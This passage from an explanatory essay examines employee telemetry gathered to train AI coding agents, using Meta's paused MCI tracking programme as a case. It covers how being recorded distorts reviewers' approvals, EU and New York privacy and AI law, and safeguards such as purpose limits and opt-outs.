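MCI collected more than many employees had expected. Allwork.Space's *Meta’s AI Click-Tracking Tool Collects More Employee Data Than Initially Disclosed* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, says MCI covered more than 200 apps and websites. It also captured emails and chats that colleagues abroad sent to US employees. One employee who analysed the log files reported that they included code changes and anything people copied and pasted. Meta called the employee's conclusions "fundamentally inaccurate" but declined to answer questions about the specific claims.

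More than 1,800 employees eventually signed a petition to scrap the programme. They worried that it would capture passwords and immigration documents, and some feared that it would help build their replacements. In early June, Meta let employees pause the tracking for 30 minutes at a time and allowed some to request exemptions, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Rolls Back Parts of Employee Tracking Tool* (2026).

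Later that month, an engineer discovered that people across the company could open the collected data. The internal security notice covered 45,000 database tables, which included private conversations and performance data, according to WIRED's *Meta Exposed Data Internally From Its Controversial Employee-Tracking Program*. Bosworth acknowledged that the programme had not met the standards in its own privacy review. Meta said it had no indication that any employee had accessed the data improperly. It paused the programme on 22 June (Stan, 2026, *Meta pauses its employee mouse-tracking program over data-security fears*).

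Meta says MCI is suspended, not cancelled, and has indicated that participation would be optional if it returned. The suspension was still in place in mid-September, and no restart has been reported since. Meta has not said whether it trained any model on the data. The case is therefore evidence about collecting telemetry from employees, not about whether training on such data improves a model or changes the people recorded.

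Meta had also promised not to use the data in performance reviews. In July, 26 employees sued the company over planned layoffs, alleging that it had used keystroke and activity data, among other things, to choose whom to dismiss. They said this counted against people who had been on medical or family leave. Meta replied that the claims lack merit and that people, not AI, made the decisions (ABC News, *26 Meta employees sue*, 2026). A judge indicated he would not immediately block most of the disputed layoffs, according to Law360's *Meta Staffers Fight Uphill To Block Allegedly AI-Targeted Cuts*. The allegation is unproven and doesn't establish that MCI data played any part. But employees who read about it may reasonably wonder where their own records will end up, and that is enough to change how they behave.

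### How recording changes the signal

Supervisors who think a log could affect their jobs have a reason to manage what it records. They will rush if they expect their employer to reward speed, and may leave patches open while they do something else if they expect it to reward care. If management is keen on the agent, supervisors may feel that rejecting its work is risky.

Each reaction distorts the signal differently. In the earlier response-time example, a hasty supervisor made a piece of work look twice as good as it was. Lingering makes work look worse than it is. With a true preference of r = 1 and caution of a = 1, the mean decision time is 0.76. An engineer who waits another 0.76 before clicking, to look thorough, halves the estimated preference to 0.5.

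Recording does the most damage when it makes reviewers reluctant to reject work. Suppose that once the company starts recording them, the reviewers in the earlier acceptance-rate example accept half of the faulty patches they would previously have rejected. They now accept 60% of faulty patches instead of 20%. The overall acceptance rate rises from 72.5% to 84.5%, so the reward goes up even though the agent hasn't changed. The share of all patches that are faulty but accepted triples, from 6% to 18%.

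Nobody seems to have measured how people who supervise AI agents react to being recorded, but many studies have examined electronic monitoring at work. *A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2022) combined 94 samples totalling more than 23,000 people. Monitoring had practically no average relationship with performance (a correlation of −0.01) and a small positive one with stress (0.11). Workers had better attitudes when employers monitored them openly and less invasively. A second meta-analysis, by Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), found almost the same correlations for performance and stress. It also linked monitoring to slightly lower job satisfaction and slightly more counterproductive behaviour, such as breaking rules.

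These effects are small, and they concern output and attitudes, not how carefully people check things. An average of zero can also hide changes in opposite directions. In Aiello and Kolb's (1995) laboratory study of data entry, monitoring made skilled workers faster and less skilled workers slower. If code reviewers reacted the same way, a developer could mistake differences in their speed for differences in how much they liked the patches.

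It's better to measure these reactions than to avoid them by recording people secretly, which would be illegal in many places and would stop working as soon as anyone found out. A team that already plants known faults can compare detection rates before and after it announces the recording, ideally starting with a random half of its engineers.

### European data-protection law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, covers any record that an employer can link to a person, including a log of a supervisor's pauses and approvals. The employer needs a legal basis for collecting such records, must tell people what it collects and why, and may keep only what the purpose requires.

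Consent is usually a poor legal basis at work because it must be freely given, and few employees feel free to refuse their employer. Employers more often rely on "legitimate interests". To do so, they must have a real interest, the processing must be necessary to serve it, and that interest must not unfairly override the employee's rights. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, accepted that this basis can in principle cover the development of AI models.

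Keystroke logging is harder to justify. *Opinion 2/2017 on data processing at work*, issued by the European Data Protection Board's predecessor, calls software that logs remote workers' keystrokes and mouse movements disproportionate, and says employers are very unlikely to be able to justify it as a legitimate interest. The opinion isn't binding, and it concerned employers monitoring their staff. A developer could argue that training is different, but would have to explain why it needs every keystroke when the final edit might be enough.

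In December 2024, the French data protection authority fined a property company €40,000 over software that took regular screenshots and treated staff as inactive when they hadn't touched the keyboard or mouse for a few minutes. The regulator pointed out that people may be working during that time, for example in a meeting or on the phone. Dwell time is an unreliable training signal for the same reason.

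The GDPR also generally bars employers from reusing data for a purpose incompatible with the one they collected it for. A lawyer at NOYB, an Austrian privacy group, told Reuters that feeding an employee's chats into an AI model breaks this rule, because the employee wrote them to do their job. The Next Web's *Meta’s employee mouse-click tracking tool is collecting EU data* (2026) adds that, on NOYB's reading, Meta can be in breach without actively monitoring anyone in Europe. Meta told the Irish regulator that European employees' data was not part of the tool's "primary purpose". The regulator had not opened a formal investigation by 1 June, so NOYB's argument remains untested.

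An approval click raises the same question. An engineer clicks to merge a patch, and if the company later uses that click as a training reward, it has changed the click's purpose. The safest approach is to state the training purpose before collecting any data.

A log full of chats and code may identify its author even after names are removed. People in the EU have rights to see and delete their personal data, but Meta told employees that nobody could look up or delete one person's records because it would separate MCI data from identifying information. National law can add conditions. In Germany, an employer with a works council generally needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor staff.

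### The EU AI Act

Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions at work from biometric data, except for medical or safety reasons. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Biometric data includes behaviour as well as faces and fingerprints. The European Commission's guidelines on prohibited practices, published that month, say that the ban covers inferring emotions from the way someone types, but not from the content of what they write. An employer in the EU therefore can't use a system that detects an engineer's frustration from typing rhythm, but the ban doesn't stop the employer from using a language model to identify "no, use the other library" as a complaint. Rewarding an agent based on the facial reactions of its supervising engineers would very probably be illegal.

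The Act's introductory text counts satisfaction as an emotion but not fatigue, so a system that used typing patterns to find tired reviewers could fall outside the ban, even though using the same patterns to find satisfied reviewers would fall inside it. How the ban applies to response times is less clear. A developer who uses a pause to estimate how much better one patch is than another is inferring a preference, which isn't obviously an emotion. That argument is much harder to defend if the developer labels the same output "user satisfaction".

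The Act also sets duties for "high-risk" systems, such as those that assess loan applicants or job candidates. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively and stay aware of automation bias. Organisations that use them must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Training such a system to win quick approvals would work against these duties, even if every approval were genuine.

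Most coding agents aren't high-risk in this sense. But an AI system that uses telemetry to evaluate reviewers probably is, because the high-risk list includes systems for monitoring and evaluating workers' performance and behaviour. An employer must tell workers and their representatives before using one.

Under the original text, these high-risk duties apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying them until 2 December 2027 at the latest for systems used in employment and lending. The proposal kept the ban on inferring emotions. A company that intends to rely on the later date should check the amended law first.

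### A notice rule in the United States

American employees generally have much less protection. New York State's electronic monitoring law, in force since May 2022, requires private employers who monitor email, phone or internet use to give new employees written notice, obtain their acknowledgement and post the notice where employees can see it. Penalties start at $500 for a first offence and rise to $3,000 for the third and later ones.

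The law requires employers to notify employees but not to get their permission. An employee who acknowledges the notice hasn't agreed to anything, and the employer doesn't have to offer an opt-out or say whether it will train AI on the records. A company could follow this law and still collect telemetry from people who are trying to look good because they know they are being recorded.

### Terms that protect people and the data

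A company should write down which signals it collects and what each one is for, and decide separately on any new use. A purpose such as "improving our AI" is too broad, because it could cover both training the agent to copy a corrected patch and rewarding it for a three-second approval.

Telemetry should also stay out of performance reviews, and the company has to enforce this with technical controls as well as promise it. Managers shouldn't be able to open the logs, and the company should record everyone who does open them. The hypothetical team's tests complicate this, because an engineer who misses many planted faults may need help. The team can send those results to someone who arranges training or a lighter workload but has no say over pay or dismissal.

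The response-time methods work best when they compare each person's decisions with that person's other decisions, which seems to conflict with aggregation. The developer can make these comparisons without collecting raw times if software on the engineer's machine ranks the day's reviews from fastest to slowest and sends only the ranks. For measuring oversight, averages over groups of, say, at least ten people would usually be enough.

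The company can delete most of the detail quickly. For checks after 30 and 90 days, it needs to know which patch caused a fault, but not how long the engineer paused before approving it. If second reviews take place monthly, it can delete the records of those pauses once that month's reviews are complete. But for high-risk systems, the AI Act requires organisations to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months. The company can keep those logs in a separate audit store that the training team can't access. Deleting a log doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it, so engineers need time to object before training begins.

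An opt-out is real only if refusing has no negative consequences for the engineer. If managers know who has refused, some people will agree only to avoid attention. Stanton and Barnes-Farrell (1996) found in a laboratory experiment that people who could delay or prevent monitoring felt more in control and performed better. One experiment from the 1990s is weak evidence, but it suggests that an opt-out may improve the data from those who agree to be recorded.

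Opting out also changes whose data remains. Suppose a company has 50 careful engineers, who accept 20% of faulty patches, and 50 hasty ones, who accept 60%, and each reviews the same number of patches. In the table, 60% of one group opts out and 20% of the other.

| | Careful engineers recorded | Hasty engineers recorded | Faulty patches accepted, according to the log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody opts out | 50 | 50 | 40% |
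| Mostly careful engineers opt out | 20 | 40 | 47% |
| Mostly hasty engineers opt out | 40 | 20 | 33% |

In the second row, hasty engineers supply two-thirds of the training data, so the agent learns mainly from the people who are easiest to satisfy. In the third row, the data is better, but the log makes oversight look stronger than it is. Mark Zuckerberg defended MCI partly by saying that Meta's employees were more intelligent than the contractors it could hire instead. If the employees he most wanted to record were also the most likely to refuse, an opt-out would remove much of that advantage.

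The company can correct for this by giving more weight to the kinds of engineers who are underrepresented. In the second row, counting each careful engineer 2.5 times and each hasty one 1.25 times brings the figure back to 40%. This requires an earlier measure of who is careful, and the company has to assume that the missing engineers review like the recorded ones. Short pauses in recording are harder to correct for, because they remove particular tasks instead of particular people. If engineers switch off recording whenever they handle passwords or customer data, the log will contain few reviews of the patches where a missed fault could do the most harm.
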